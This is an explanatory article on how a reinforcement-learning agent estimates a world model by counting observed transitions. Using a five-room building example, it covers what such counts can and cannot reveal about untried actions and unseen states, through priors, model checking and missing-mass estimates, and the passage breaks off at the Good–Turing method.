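# Learning a world model only from experienced transitions: what an agent can and cannot know about unvisited states

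## What is a world model built by counting transitions?

A world model is an agent's estimate of where each action leads from each situation it can be in. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or, in economics, a person or a firm. An agent with a world model can plan, which means working out where a course of action would lead before taking it. Several fields study how to build such a model from experience, including reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards), control engineering, automata theory and economics.

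The simplest way to build a world model is to count transitions. After each step, the agent records the state it was in, the action it took and the state it reached. For each state and action, it uses the observed frequency of each next state as its estimate of that state's probability. The method is decades old and still current. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies what learning algorithms a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) can learn while interacting with an environment, gives the same counting formulas. The counts cover only what the agent has done, and much theory concerns what it can still conclude about the rest of the environment and how it can act safely there.

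### The vocabulary

A state is a situation the environment can be in, such as the agent being in the hall, and an action is something the agent can do there, such as opening the left door. A transition is one step of experience, consisting of a state, the agent's action and the state that followed. For example, the agent is in the hall, opens the left door and ends up in the kitchen. The same action can have different results in different states, so the agent counts its visits to each state-action pair, which is one action in one state.

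A Markov decision process, or MDP, is an environment with rewards in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Snakes and ladders comes close, though the player makes no choices. The next square depends on the current square and the dice, not on how the counter got there. A door that opens only on Tuesdays breaks this condition unless the state includes the day of the week. An agent that left out the day would mix its counts from Tuesdays with counts from other days, which should be kept separate.

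A policy is a rule that fixes an action for each state, for instance "if it is raining, take the bus; otherwise walk". The value of a state is the total future reward the agent expects from it, with later rewards discounted, much as most people would rather have £100 today than next year. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the rate: a reward that arrives k steps later counts γ^k times its face amount, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps off counts for about 35% of it. Zhang, Tang and Yao (2016), in *Success Probability of Exploration*, give the standard equation for the value of a state s under a policy π:

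$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,\bigl[R(s,\pi(s),s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\bigr]$$

P is the probability of landing in s′, and R is the reward for that step. A state's value is the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states.

### Counting in a small building

If the agent knew P, the rest would be computation. It does not, so it estimates P from its record. Write N(s,a) for the number of times the agent took action a in state s, and N(s,a,s′) for the number of those times it ended up in s′. The estimate is the obvious ratio:

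$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

Now take an agent that moves about a building. It has been in three rooms, A, B and C, and each offers two actions, "walk" and "door". Its record so far is 28 steps long. From A, "walk" led to B 8 times and back to A twice, and "door" led back to A twice. From B, "walk" led to C 8 times. From C, "walk" led to A 8 times. The agent never tried the door in B or the door in C. Dividing the counts gives the whole of its world model:

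| Pair | Times tried | Leads to A | Leads to B | Leads to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-walk | 10 | 2/10 = 0.2 | 8/10 = 0.8 | 0/10 = 0 |
| A-door | 2 | 2/2 = 1 | 0/2 = 0 | 0/2 = 0 |
| B-walk | 8 | 0/8 = 0 | 0/8 = 0 | 8/8 = 1 |
| B-door | 0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| C-walk | 8 | 8/8 = 1 | 0/8 = 0 | 0/8 = 0 |
| C-door | 0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

The 0/10 in the top row is a fairly bold estimate, since it gives landing in C zero probability after only ten tries. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) criticizes plain counting for this, because a model that starts from prior probabilities generally keeps some chance for outcomes the agent has not yet seen. The 0/0 further down is undefined, so an agent that needs an estimate there has to get it another way, for example by adding a few imaginary observations to every row (a "pseudocount").

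For a pair the agent has tried, a good argument for the ratio is that it is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed record most probable. If the true chance of reaching B from A-walk is p, the chance of the agent's particular run of eight successes and two failures is p^8(1−p)^2, which is highest at p = 0.8. At p = 0.5, that run would be about a seventh as likely. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that the estimate is unbiased and converges to the true value as the number of samples goes to infinity. For a table like this one, that means infinitely many samples of every row.

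The agent does not know the following facts. The door in B leads to a larder, D, and both actions in D lead back to A. The door in C leads to a cellar, E, which has no way out. Entering C gives a reward of 0.1, entering D gives 1, and everything else gives 0. The untried door in B is therefore the best choice in the building and the one in C is the worst, but their rows in the table are identical.

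### Planning as if the table were true

Once the agent has estimated a model, it usually plans with that model in place of the real environment. Control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers call this certainty equivalence. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) describes it as computing the behaviour the agent would choose if it were certain that its estimate was identical to the true environment.

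For the rooms the computation fits on a napkin. The planner needs some rule for the two 0/0 rows, and the simplest is to leave them out and compare only the actions the agent has tried. That leaves a real choice in room A alone, and walking turns out to be better there. With γ = 0.9 the values satisfy

$$V(A)=0.9\,[0.8\,V(B)+0.2\,V(A)],\quad V(B)=0.1+0.9\,V(C),\quad V(C)=0.9\,V(A)$$

and the solution is V(A) ≈ 0.304, V(B) ≈ 0.346 and V(C) ≈ 0.274. The alternative in A, the door, costs a step and leaves the agent where it was, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.304 ≈ 0.274. The agent concludes that it should go round and round from A to B to C, collecting 0.1 on each lap.

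This is correct for the table but ten times too low for the building. A lap through the larder (A, B, D, A) takes as many steps as a lap through C but gives a reward of 1 instead of 0.1. If the agent always took the door in B, every room on its lap would therefore be worth ten times as much, about 3.46 for B. The cellar is always worth 0.

Certainty equivalence also ignores how much evidence supports each estimate. An estimate of 0.8 from ten tries produces the same plan as an estimate of 0.8 from ten thousand. The agent can reduce this problem by continuing to learn as it acts. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* criticizes methods that split an agent's life into a learning phase and an acting phase, because the split is arbitrary and, if the environment later changes, a policy that was once optimal can become a poor one without anybody noticing. The survey prefers methods in which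 the agent updates the model at every step and replans with the latest one. If the agent's 29th step is another successful walk from A to B, the estimate changes from 8/10 to 9/11 and the agent solves the equations again.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove good bounds on how much data certainty equivalence needs, but only for a learner with a "generative model", a simulator it can query about any state and action. Their learner samples every state-action pair equally often, and they point out that a complete estimate needs at least one transition for each pair (or for each pair and time step, if the environment changes over time). The five rooms have ten pairs, so one transition from each would have given a crude estimate of the whole building. The agent has 28 transitions but has covered only four pairs, because it has to walk to a room before it can try anything there.

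### Two kinds of uncertainty

The numbers in the table leave the agent unsure about the future for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment and remains however much data there is, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares guessing whether a coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word.

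Both kinds of uncertainty can appear in one row. When the agent tries to walk from A, it sometimes stays put, so it could not predict the next attempt even if it knew the exact chance of this happening. It also doesn't know the exact chance, because it has only ten tries to estimate it from. At the door in B, the uncertainty is all epistemic, because the door always leads to the same place.

The difference affects which stored transitions an agent should replay to improve its learning. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) compares ways of choosing them in a small grid world with very noisy rewards near the start and one large, reliable reward at the far end. When the agent chose transitions with the largest prediction errors, it kept replaying those from the noisy squares, where errors always stay large. A rule based on information gain, which used one over the visit count as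 an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, shifted replay to the new squares at the far end, and the agent learned better. In a world small enough for a table, then, the visit count is a decent measure of how much the agent has left to learn about a state.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample to the common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. All the data come from one place, where every label is a fair coin flip. The question is about a second place, where the label equals a hidden bit. No amount of data from the first place gives any information about the bit, so the uncertainty stays at exactly one bit, but a single observation in the second place removes it. Young proves that in this case the usual definition (what more of the same data removes) contradicts the usual measure (the information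 that the hidden facts carry about the answer). Young proposes splitting epistemic uncertainty into the kind that more of the same data would reduce and the kind that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

The untried doors fit this construction closely. Another thousand laps of A, B and C would let the agent estimate the 0.8 precisely but, as long as it assumes no connection between laps and doors, would teach it nothing about the door in B. Pushing that door once would show it the larder. More experience could therefore remove the agent's ignorance about the doors only if that experience includes trying them.

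Researchers still disagree about whether the two words are worth keeping. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource, such as more data, extra features or a richer set of candidate models, and that the words are precise once that resource is named. This seems right. In the rooms example, suppose the agent fails to leave A whenever the floor is wet. If it cannot sense the floor, the 0.2 is chance, but if it starts recording wet and dry as separate states, the 0.2 turns out to have been ignorance.

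### Three gaps in the record

The most familiar gap is a state-action pair that has been tried only a few times. A-door's estimate of 1 for "back to A" looks as reliable as B-walk's 1, but it rests on two tries. If the door led somewhere else three times in ten, the agent would still see two returns out of two about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Further tries shrink the error, and statistical methods can estimate how fast.

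The agent has no estimate for an untried pair in a visited state, like B-door or C-door. It does know that B-door exists, because it has been in B and seen that the door was available. It can therefore list the outcome as unknown and weigh whether finding out is worth the effort.

If the agent does not suspect that a state exists, its table has no entry for that state. The larder has no row and no column, so the agent cannot give it any probability. If the agent filled in the B-door row by giving A, B and C a probability of one third each, that split would be wrong, as would any other split among the three, because the door leads to none of them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman would call this model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the right answer is among the candidates. They distinguish it from approximation uncertainty, which is doubt about how close the learner has come to the best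 candidate. But an agent can know about a state it has not visited. If it had a floor plan showing five rooms, it would add rows and columns for D and E, with 0/0 in their own rows, and could then give them some probability.

Ordinary MDP theory mostly assumes that the agent knows every state and action in advance. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) object in *MDPs with Unawareness* that real decision makers often don't. Someone buying insurance may not have thought of every contingency, and someone new to a video game may know neither all its states nor all the moves it allows. They regard unknown states as the easier problem, because an agent that knows its actions can add a new state to its table when it reaches one. Unknown actions are harder, since a player who has found five moves in some position may have no idea whether there is a sixth. To represent the search for new actions, they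 give the agent a special "explore" action.

By that measure, the agent in the rooms is in a fairly good position, because it knows that the only actions in every room are "walk" and "door". It will learn of the larder the first time it opens the door in B, but it has walked on to C on all eight of its visits to B so far.

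## What do the counts say about an action never tried?

A short probability argument proves that the agent would learn nothing about the door in B from more laps, and shows where any belief about the door must come from.

### Two buildings, one record

Imagine two buildings that differ only in the door in B. In the larder building the door leads to the larder, as it really does, and in the cellar building it leads to the cellar. Everything else is the same, including the 0.8 chance that a walk from A succeeds. The probability that a building M produces the agent's record is a product with two factors for each step:

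$$P(\text{record}\mid M)=\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;P_M(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The factor π(a_t | h_t) is the probability that the agent chooses its action given everything that happened before step t. It is the same in both buildings because the agent's choice depends only on its record. The building's factor, P_M, is also the same in both because the record contains only pairs the agent has tried, and the buildings agree on those. Over the 28 steps, the building's factors multiply to 0.8^8 × 0.2^2 ≈ 0.0067 in either case.

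Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{larder}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{cellar}\mid\text{record})}=\frac{0.0067}{0.0067}\times\frac{P(\text{larder})}{P(\text{cellar})}=\frac{P(\text{larder})}{P(\text{cellar})}$$

If the agent initially thought the untried action was three times as likely to lead to the larder as to the cellar, it should still think so after a million laps without trying it.

The counts do provide evidence about a pair the agent has tried. In a building where the walk from A succeeds only 70% of the time, the record has a probability of about 0.0052, which already puts the odds at 1.3 to 1 against that building. After 1,000 tries with 800 successes, the odds against it would be more than a hundred billion to one.

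Murjani and Patel (2026) prove the general result in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* and check it in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. If two models give the same probability to every history that a policy can produce, no amount of data from that policy will move the odds between them from the prior odds. In simulations of four small environments, data from the agent's habitual policy gave exactly zero evidence for one rival model over the other in all ten runs.

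They also show that visiting every state is not enough. In one of their examples, a freight planner avoids a route for one period whenever a shipment on it arrives late. The planner has records of shipments on that route, some of them late, but it cannot learn from them whether lateness carries over to the next period, because it never uses the route right after a late shipment. A single shipment sent then would settle it. The agent in the rooms has the same problem with the door in B.

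In an ordinary MDP, telling candidate models apart depends on whether the record includes a state-action pair on which they differ. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) calls these "identifying" pairs. It considers data gathered in several environments, and counts the data as sufficient to tell them apart only if, for any two environments, some identifying pair has a nonzero probability of appearing in the data from both.

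A gap in the data can do harm even when the data cover everything a good policy needs. *Hybrid RL* (2022) describes two MDPs, each with a start state, a state where every action earns a reward of 1, and a third state that the data never reach. The data cover the best route completely but are consistent with both MDPs, and an agent that breaks ties badly may go to the third state, where it has no information about which action is right.

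The proof depends on the agent knowing nothing about the building beyond its record, which is why the agent's choices cancel out. If the record came instead from a caretaker who knew the building, the caretaker's habit of never touching a certain door would itself be evidence about what is behind it.

### Imaginary counts

Since the record is silent on the door, any probability the agent gives it must come from the prior. The standard way to combine a prior with counts is a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads the agent's belief over all the possible versions of a row. It has one positive number α for each possible next state, and the density it gives to a row of probabilities p is proportional to the product of the terms p(s′)^(α(s′)−1). The probability of the observed transitions is the product of the terms p(s′)^N(s,a,s′). Multiplying the two just adds the exponents, so the posterior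 is another Dirichlet distribution with α + N in place of α. The agent's prediction for the next step is

$$P(s'\mid s,a,\text{record})=\frac{\alpha(s')+N(s,a,s')}{\sum_{x}\bigl[\alpha(x)+N(s,a,x)\bigr]}$$

The α's thus behave like transitions that the agent imagines it has already seen. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes one imaginary count per state as a common choice in the absence of prior knowledge. Give the agent the floor plan with five rooms, and the rows for A and B become:

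| Pair | Times tried | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-walk | 10 | 3/15 = 0.20 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 1/15 ≈ 0.07 | 1/15 ≈ 0.07 | 1/15 ≈ 0.07 |
| A-door | 2 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |
| B-walk | 8 | 1/13 ≈ 0.08 | 1/13 ≈ 0.08 | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 | 1/13 ≈ 0.08 | 1/13 ≈ 0.08 |
| B-door | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

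The zeros and undefined fractions of plain counting are gone. After a thousand more laps, the estimate for A-walk to B will be close to 0.8, but all five entries in the B-door row will still be one fifth, because the agent will have added no counts to that row.

The designer has to choose the size of the imaginary counts. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (Little and Sommer, 2011) uses one per transition in some of its simulated worlds but a quarter in its mazes, where a given action usually has the same result. A quarter would give A-walk to B a probability of 8.25/11.25 ≈ 0.73. One per state is far too many in a large environment. With 10,000 rooms on the list, eight successes in ten tries would give B a probability of 9/10,010, less than a tenth of a percent. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013) discusses this problem and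 suggests a "sparse" prior, which reserves a share of the probability for new outcomes and divides the rest among those already seen.

### Why the door stays at one fifth

The B-door row never changes because the agent's prior treats the rows as independent, so the agent updates each one separately. Dearden and colleagues prove that rows which start out independent stay independent after any amount of experience. *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) adds that under this assumption the table of counts, real and imaginary, contains everything the agent believes about the environment. The assumption is convenient but often poor. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet, 2012) calls it strong and says that such priors are inefficient in practice because they ignore structure, such as several actions having the same effect.

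An agent could instead believe that the doors in a building tend to be alike. A door is a dud if it leads back to the room it is in, and for simplicity each door always does the same thing. The agent gives 45% to the doors in A and B both being duds, 45% to neither being one, and 5% to each case where only one is. The door in B therefore starts with a 50% chance of being a dud. When the agent tries the door in A and finds that it is a dud, two of the four cases drop out, and the chance that the door in B is a dud rises to 0.45/0.50 = 90%. With independent rows (25% for each case), it would have stayed at 50%.

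This does not contradict the theorem. From the beginning, the agent believed that among buildings where A's door is a dud, a dud in B was nine times as likely as a working door. The tries in A ruled out the other buildings but did not change those odds, which came from the prior. The prior was misleading here, since the door in B leads to the larder. Still, an agent's experience can affect its predictions about an untried pair only if its prior links rows.

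### Two different fifths

Suppose the building also has a lift, which the agent has taken 1,000 times, arriving 200 times at each of the five rooms. With one imaginary count per room, the agent gives each room a probability of 201/1005, or exactly one fifth. It makes the same prediction for the door in B, even though it has never tried that door.

Suppose that reaching the larder is worth 1 and that some other action always yields 0.3. If the agent has only one choice to make, it should take the 0.3, because the lift and the door are each worth 0.2 on average. If it will face the choice many times, the lift is still worse than the 0.3, but the door may be worth trying. Under the Dirichlet prior, there is a 24% chance (0.7^4) that the door leads to the larder more than 30% of the time, in which case the agent would want to keep using it. The agent would also learn about the door quickly, since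 one trip through it to the larder would raise the predicted probability of getting there from 1/5 to 2/6, whereas one more lift ride to the larder would raise the lift's only from 0.200 to 0.201.

With smaller imaginary counts, the agent would learn even faster. At 0.01 per room, it would again start by giving each room a probability of one fifth, but a single trip to the larder would raise the larder's probability to 1.01/1.05, or 96%. That would suit an agent that expects each door always to lead to the same place.

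A model that stores only probabilities loses the counts, which the agent needs to judge how uncertain its estimates are. Dearden and colleagues criticize methods that keep a single best estimate of the environment for this reason. Their agent adds to each action's expected value the gain it expects from learning the action's true value, and that gain falls to nearly zero once the agent is confident. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) describes a more thorough approach that makes the counts part of the state. Being in B with an untried door is then a different state from being in B after a thousand tries, so the agent can plan for what it will learn. The drawback is that the resulting MDP has infinitely many states.

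### Filling the empty row

Many programs do not keep a full prior, but they must still fill the 0/0 rows before they can plan. Programmers have done this in very different ways.

- **Equal chances.** *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives every state the same probability in an untried row.
- **Stay put.** *StateCraft* (2026), a project on video world models, compares policies on a transition model estimated from recorded data, in which an unobserved transition leaves the state as it was.
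- **Best case.** R-MAX, an algorithm that *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes, assumes that an insufficiently tried pair returns the agent to the same state with the maximum reward. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) gets its optimism from imaginary counts that it places only on an invented extra state.
- **Worst case.** *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (2022) moves the probability of rarely seen transitions to an invented state that the agent can never leave.

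Some methods combine these approaches. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* gives every next state an equal chance for an untried pair, but then subtracts a penalty for lack of data that is large enough to push the pair's value to zero, the worst case. *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (2021) fills the row with zeros, as if nothing came next, and then adds a bonus to encourage exploration. In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), the table starts with every pair ending the episode with a reward of 4.

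The rooms show how much hangs on the choice. Take the agent without its floor plan, so that only A, B and C are on its list, and keep the observed frequencies for the pairs it has tried. Let the discount factor be 0.9 and the maximum reward 1, and let a door that leads back to the same room pay nothing except in the best case. The planner then arrives at these values:

| Rule for untried doors | In B: walk / door | In C: walk / door | What the agent does |
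|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of A, B, C | 0.363 / 0.325 | 0.287 / 0.292 | Walks on from B, then takes the door in C to the cellar |
| Stay put | 0.346 / 0.312 | 0.274 / 0.246 | Goes round A, B and C forever |
| Best case | 9.1 / 10 | 7.9 / 10 | Takes the door in B and finds the larder, but later ends up in the cellar |
| Worst case | 0.346 / 0 | 0.274 / 0 | Goes round A, B and C forever |

The agent with the best-case rule and a threshold of one visit enters the larder twice, once for each untried action there. It then has nothing left to test in the larder, so it goes on to the door in C, which the rule still values at 10.

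Assigning every room an equal chance is itself an assumption, and it leads this agent to the cellar. The result also depends on which rooms are on the list. If the agent has the floor plan, spreads its guess evenly over all five rooms and assumes that D and E give no reward, it prefers to walk on from C, by 0.274 to 0.271. If it guessed a reward of just 0.01 for each of the unseen rooms, it would choose the cellar again.

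All four rules fit the 28 steps equally well, so choosing one is a decision about how to act without data, and a designer may have good reasons for one or another. Worst-case filling makes sense when nobody can collect more data, and best-case filling makes sense when a mistake does little harm. Under any of the rules, the filled-in row is an assumption and not something the agent learned about the building.

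### Rooms that are not on the list

A Dirichlet prior is defined over a list of possible next states, which Dearden and colleagues assume the agent has from the start. Without the floor plan, the larder is not on that list, and imaginary counts cannot add it.

The Chinese restaurant process gets round this. In the story behind the name, customers enter a restaurant with endless tables, and each either joins an occupied table, with a probability proportional to the number already sitting there, or starts a new one. Mobin, Arnemann and Sommer, in *Information-based learning by agents in unbounded state spaces*, give each state-action pair its own restaurant. After t tries of a pair, the chance that the next try leads to a state the pair has never led to is

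$$P(\text{new})=\frac{\theta}{t+\theta}$$

where θ is a positive number that sets how readily the agent expects novelty, and a state seen n times gets n/(t+θ). With θ = 0.25, a value they found to work well in a maze of 36 rooms, the agent would give a new outcome about 2% for A-walk and 11% for A-door.

For B-door, t is 0, so the formula gives θ/θ = 1 for any θ. The agent is certain that the door leads somewhere new. It happens to be right, but it would have been just as certain before it first tried the door in A, which led back to A. The agent has no information about an untried pair, but the prior makes it certain because the restaurant for that pair has no tables yet.

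Mobin and colleagues also let the agent adjust θ according to how often new states have appeared. In the maze, this version learned faster than the one with fixed θ, although an agent that knew the number of rooms did better than both. An untried pair keeps its probability of 1 however θ is adjusted.

The agent also can't learn from any of this where a new room leads. The prior assigns one probability to reaching somewhere new, without dividing it between unvisited rooms such as the larder and the cellar. To compare a smaller model with a larger one, Mobin and colleagues add each missing state to the smaller model and give it an equal chance of leading to every state that the larger model allows. They acknowledge that this choice implicitly sets how much the agent favours discovery over practice, and that the balance may not suit every environment.

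The same problem affects state-action pairs the agent has tried, but less severely. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that a finite record cannot rule out a rare transition unless the agent knows which transitions are possible or how rare they can be.

### Hume's problem

The two buildings illustrate a problem that David Hume raised in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Logic can't justify it, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Past success can't justify it either, because arguing from past success to future success already assumes the resemblance.

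Hume's doubt also applies to actions the agent has tried. A building could behave exactly like the real one for 28 steps, after which the walk from A leads to the cellar every time. It would give the record the same probability as the real building does, so the record cannot distinguish the two. The counting agent in effect gives all such buildings a prior probability of zero, because it assumes an MDP, in which transition probabilities do not change over time. That assumption lets it use past tries of a state-action pair to predict the next try of the same pair, but it has no past tries of B-door to use.

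Bayesians usually reply that a prior can be reasonable even though the data do not prove it. Bayes' rule only specifies how to update a prior. The agent cannot avoid starting with some assumption about the door, since leaving the door out of its plans has the same result as assuming the worst about it. If the agent knows about other buildings, it has good grounds to expect a room behind the door rather than a cliff. Hume could ask why other buildings should be a guide to this one, and there is no final answer, but anyone who demands one should also stop expecting the walk from A to work tomorrow.

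This reply seems right, but it is less reassuring for untried pairs than for tried ones. Suppose one agent starts with one imaginary count for each room, and another starts with 16 for the cellar and one for each other room. After ten tries of A-walk, they estimate the chance of reaching B at 0.60 and 0.30, respectively. After 1,000 tries with 800 successes, their estimates are 0.80 and 0.79, so the choice of prior hardly matters. But neither agent has tried the door in B, so their estimates of the chance that it leads to the cellar stay at 0.2 and 0.8 after any number of laps.

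Little and Sommer prove that the Bayesian estimate loses the least information on average of any estimate an agent can make, provided that the environment was drawn from the agent's prior. They could ensure this because they generated the worlds themselves and gave the agents the same distributions as priors, but nobody can ensure it outside a simulation. The two agents can settle their disagreement by opening the door, though the one that assigns the cellar a probability of 0.8 may never consider it worth the risk.

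## Can an agent know that it has seen everything?

If the agent tried everything it could do in every room, it could in some buildings prove that there was nothing left to find.

### A complete map

If an agent has tried every action in every room it has visited, and every action led to one of those rooms, then its map of everywhere it can go is complete. The proof needs four assumptions: each action in a given room has only one possible result, that result never changes over time, the agent recognises every room it has been in, and it knows which actions are available in each room.

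If the agent has tried every action in every room it has visited, and each action always has the same result in a given room, no sequence of actions can take it to a new room. The first step into a new room would have to start from a visited room, where the agent has already tried every action and each one led to a visited room. The agent does not need to know beforehand how many rooms there are. It only has to check that its table has no empty rows and that every room it has reached has rows of its own.

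The real building breaks one of the assumptions, because the walk from A sometimes fails. If it always worked, the agent could try all ten pairs in 15 steps. It would need more than ten because it has to go back through A and B to reach rooms with untried actions. It would also have to leave the door in C until last, since the cellar has no way out. If it took that door early, it would soon have a complete map of the cellar, the only place it could still go, but it would never learn what the untried actions upstairs do. Rivest and Schapire make the same point in *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* about a robot that explores an unknown environment in one continuous run. Sooner or later the robot ends up in a part it cannot leave, and it can then learn only about that part.

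The map also covers only what the agent can reach. If the building has an attic with no stairs, the agent will never learn about it, but this doesn't make its plans worse.

Overlooking an action is much worse. Suppose the agent wants to reach the larder but has never noticed that B has a door. Its map of A, B and C could pass the check above, yet the agent would conclude that its probability of reaching the larder was 0 when it was 1. Kueffner and colleagues note that a single unseen action can completely change the value of an MDP, which makes even a probably approximately correct guarantee impossible. Such work therefore assumes that the agent is told which actions are available in each state it visits.

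### Outcomes that have not happened yet

When results depend on chance, trying each action once is not enough. An outcome with probability p stays hidden through n tries with probability (1−p)^n. The agent has taken the door in A twice and come back to A both times. An outcome with a probability of 0.78 would stay hidden through two tries about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence the agent can rule out only hidden outcomes that are more likely than that. The limits for the other pairs are lower but still high:

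| Pair | Times tried | Most likely outcome that could still be hidden (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| A-door | 2 | 0.78 |
| B-walk, C-walk | 8 | 0.31 |
| A-walk | 10 | 0.26 |
| Any pair, after many more tries | 1,000 | 0.003 |

For more than about 30 tries, 3 divided by the number of tries is a good approximation. The limit never reaches zero.

Whether this matters depends on the question being asked. Suppose each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of dropping the agent into the cellar. With γ = 0.9, the laps through A, B and C would lose only about 1% of their value, because most of the discounted reward comes before a fall is likely. But the agent's chance of eventually ending up in the cellar would rise from 0 to 1. Kueffner and colleagues give a simpler example. The probability of eventually tossing heads with a coin is 1 if the coin can land heads at all and 0 if it cannot, and no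 finite run of tails can show which is true.

This is a standard problem in statistical model checking, a field that uses simulated runs to estimate whether a system will do something, such as reach a failure state. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) points out that questions with a time limit are much easier. An observer can estimate the chance of reaching some state within 1,000 steps by watching many runs of 1,000 steps, with no other information about the system. Without the time limit, the observer needs some outside knowledge to decide when to stop watching a run that has not yet reached the state.

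### Assuming a smallest probability

An agent can rule out unseen outcomes with high confidence if it has outside knowledge of a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition. If it knows that nothing possible in the building has a probability below 0.05, then 90 tries of an action in one state are enough to rule out a further outcome with 99% confidence, because 0.95^90 is just under 0.01. To be 99% sure that it has missed nothing in any of the ten state-action pairs, the agent can allow each pair a tenth of the error, which takes 135 tries of each.

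The agent could not try the door in C 135 times, because it would never get back out of the cellar. Model checkers usually avoid this problem by assuming they can restart the system at any time.

Daca and colleagues use the smallest transition probability to decide when a run can stop. Their algorithm, which applies to systems that offer no choices, looks for signs that a run has entered a set of states it will never leave. In their example, a run keeps moving back and forth between two states. If either state had an exit with a probability of at least 0.01, the chance of missing it in 500 visits to that state would be below 1% (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007). Without this lower bound on the probability, a very unlikely exit could always remain undiscovered, and in this example it would change the chance of reaching the goal from 0.5 to 1.

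The algorithm does not need to know how many states the system has. It can be wrong about several sets during a run, so it requires more visits each time the run settles into a new one. An earlier method used the smallest probability and the number of states to fix the length of the runs in advance. That length grew exponentially with the number of states, which made the method impractical for large systems.

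In the building, 500 laps of A, B and C would show only that the agent does not leave this loop by walking. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) extends the idea to systems with choices. Its algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the chance of reaching a goal from each state, and the upper bounds start at 1. A loop can keep them at 1 without justification. If the goal is the larder, A's bound stays high because B's does, B's because C's does, and C's because A's does. Once the algorithm has identified such a loop with enough confidence, it lowers the loop's bound to that of its best exit. Here the exits are the doors in B and C, which keep a bound of 1 until the agent has tried them, so they remain worth exploring. An earlier algorithm gave the same kind of guarantee but would have run for longer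 than the age of the universe on a system with 12 states. The new one often gave reasonably precise answers within minutes.

An agent that knows how many outcomes each action has can tell when it has seen them all. If it knew that walking from A had exactly two possible results, it could stop looking for a third once it had seen both.

Kueffner and colleagues found a mistake in most of the published methods. These methods collect some data, compute a confidence bound, and collect more data if the bound is not tight enough. Even if each check is right 99% of the time, the whole procedure is right less often, because it uses the results to decide when to stop. Ashok and colleagues avoided this mistake by dividing the permitted error among all the checks, which is sound but requires more data than necessary. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold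 at every sample size at once, so the agent can check as often as it likes. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

An agent can also establish that its list of outcomes is complete. It sets aside part of its permitted error, say half, for this question. For each action, it computes a lower limit on the probability of every outcome it has seen. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.05 and the limits add up to more than 0.95, there is no room for another outcome. When the agent does not know how many states there are, it can use half of that share on the first 1,000 states it meets, a quarter on the next 1,000 and so on, without ever running out.

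The weak point of this approach is the assumed lower limit on transition probabilities. Daca and colleagues think it is a light assumption in many realistic cases, such as chemical reactions, where the limits on reaction rates are typically known. But Kueffner and colleagues cite others in the field who object that a lower limit is hard to justify for quantities such as error rates, even when the possible errors are known. The agent can't check the limit from its own record either. If the door in A led to the cellar once in a thousand times and the agent assumed a limit of 0.05, there is about a 91% chance that it would never reach the cellar in 90 tries and would wrongly conclude, with 99% confidence, that the door was safe.

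### Estimating how much is missing

The agent could ask how much is left to find, rather than whether anything is. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the probability that the next observation will be something not yet seen. The best-known way to estimate it is the Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of things seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a collector catches 200 butterflies and 14 of them belong to species caught only once, the estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 14/200, or 7%.

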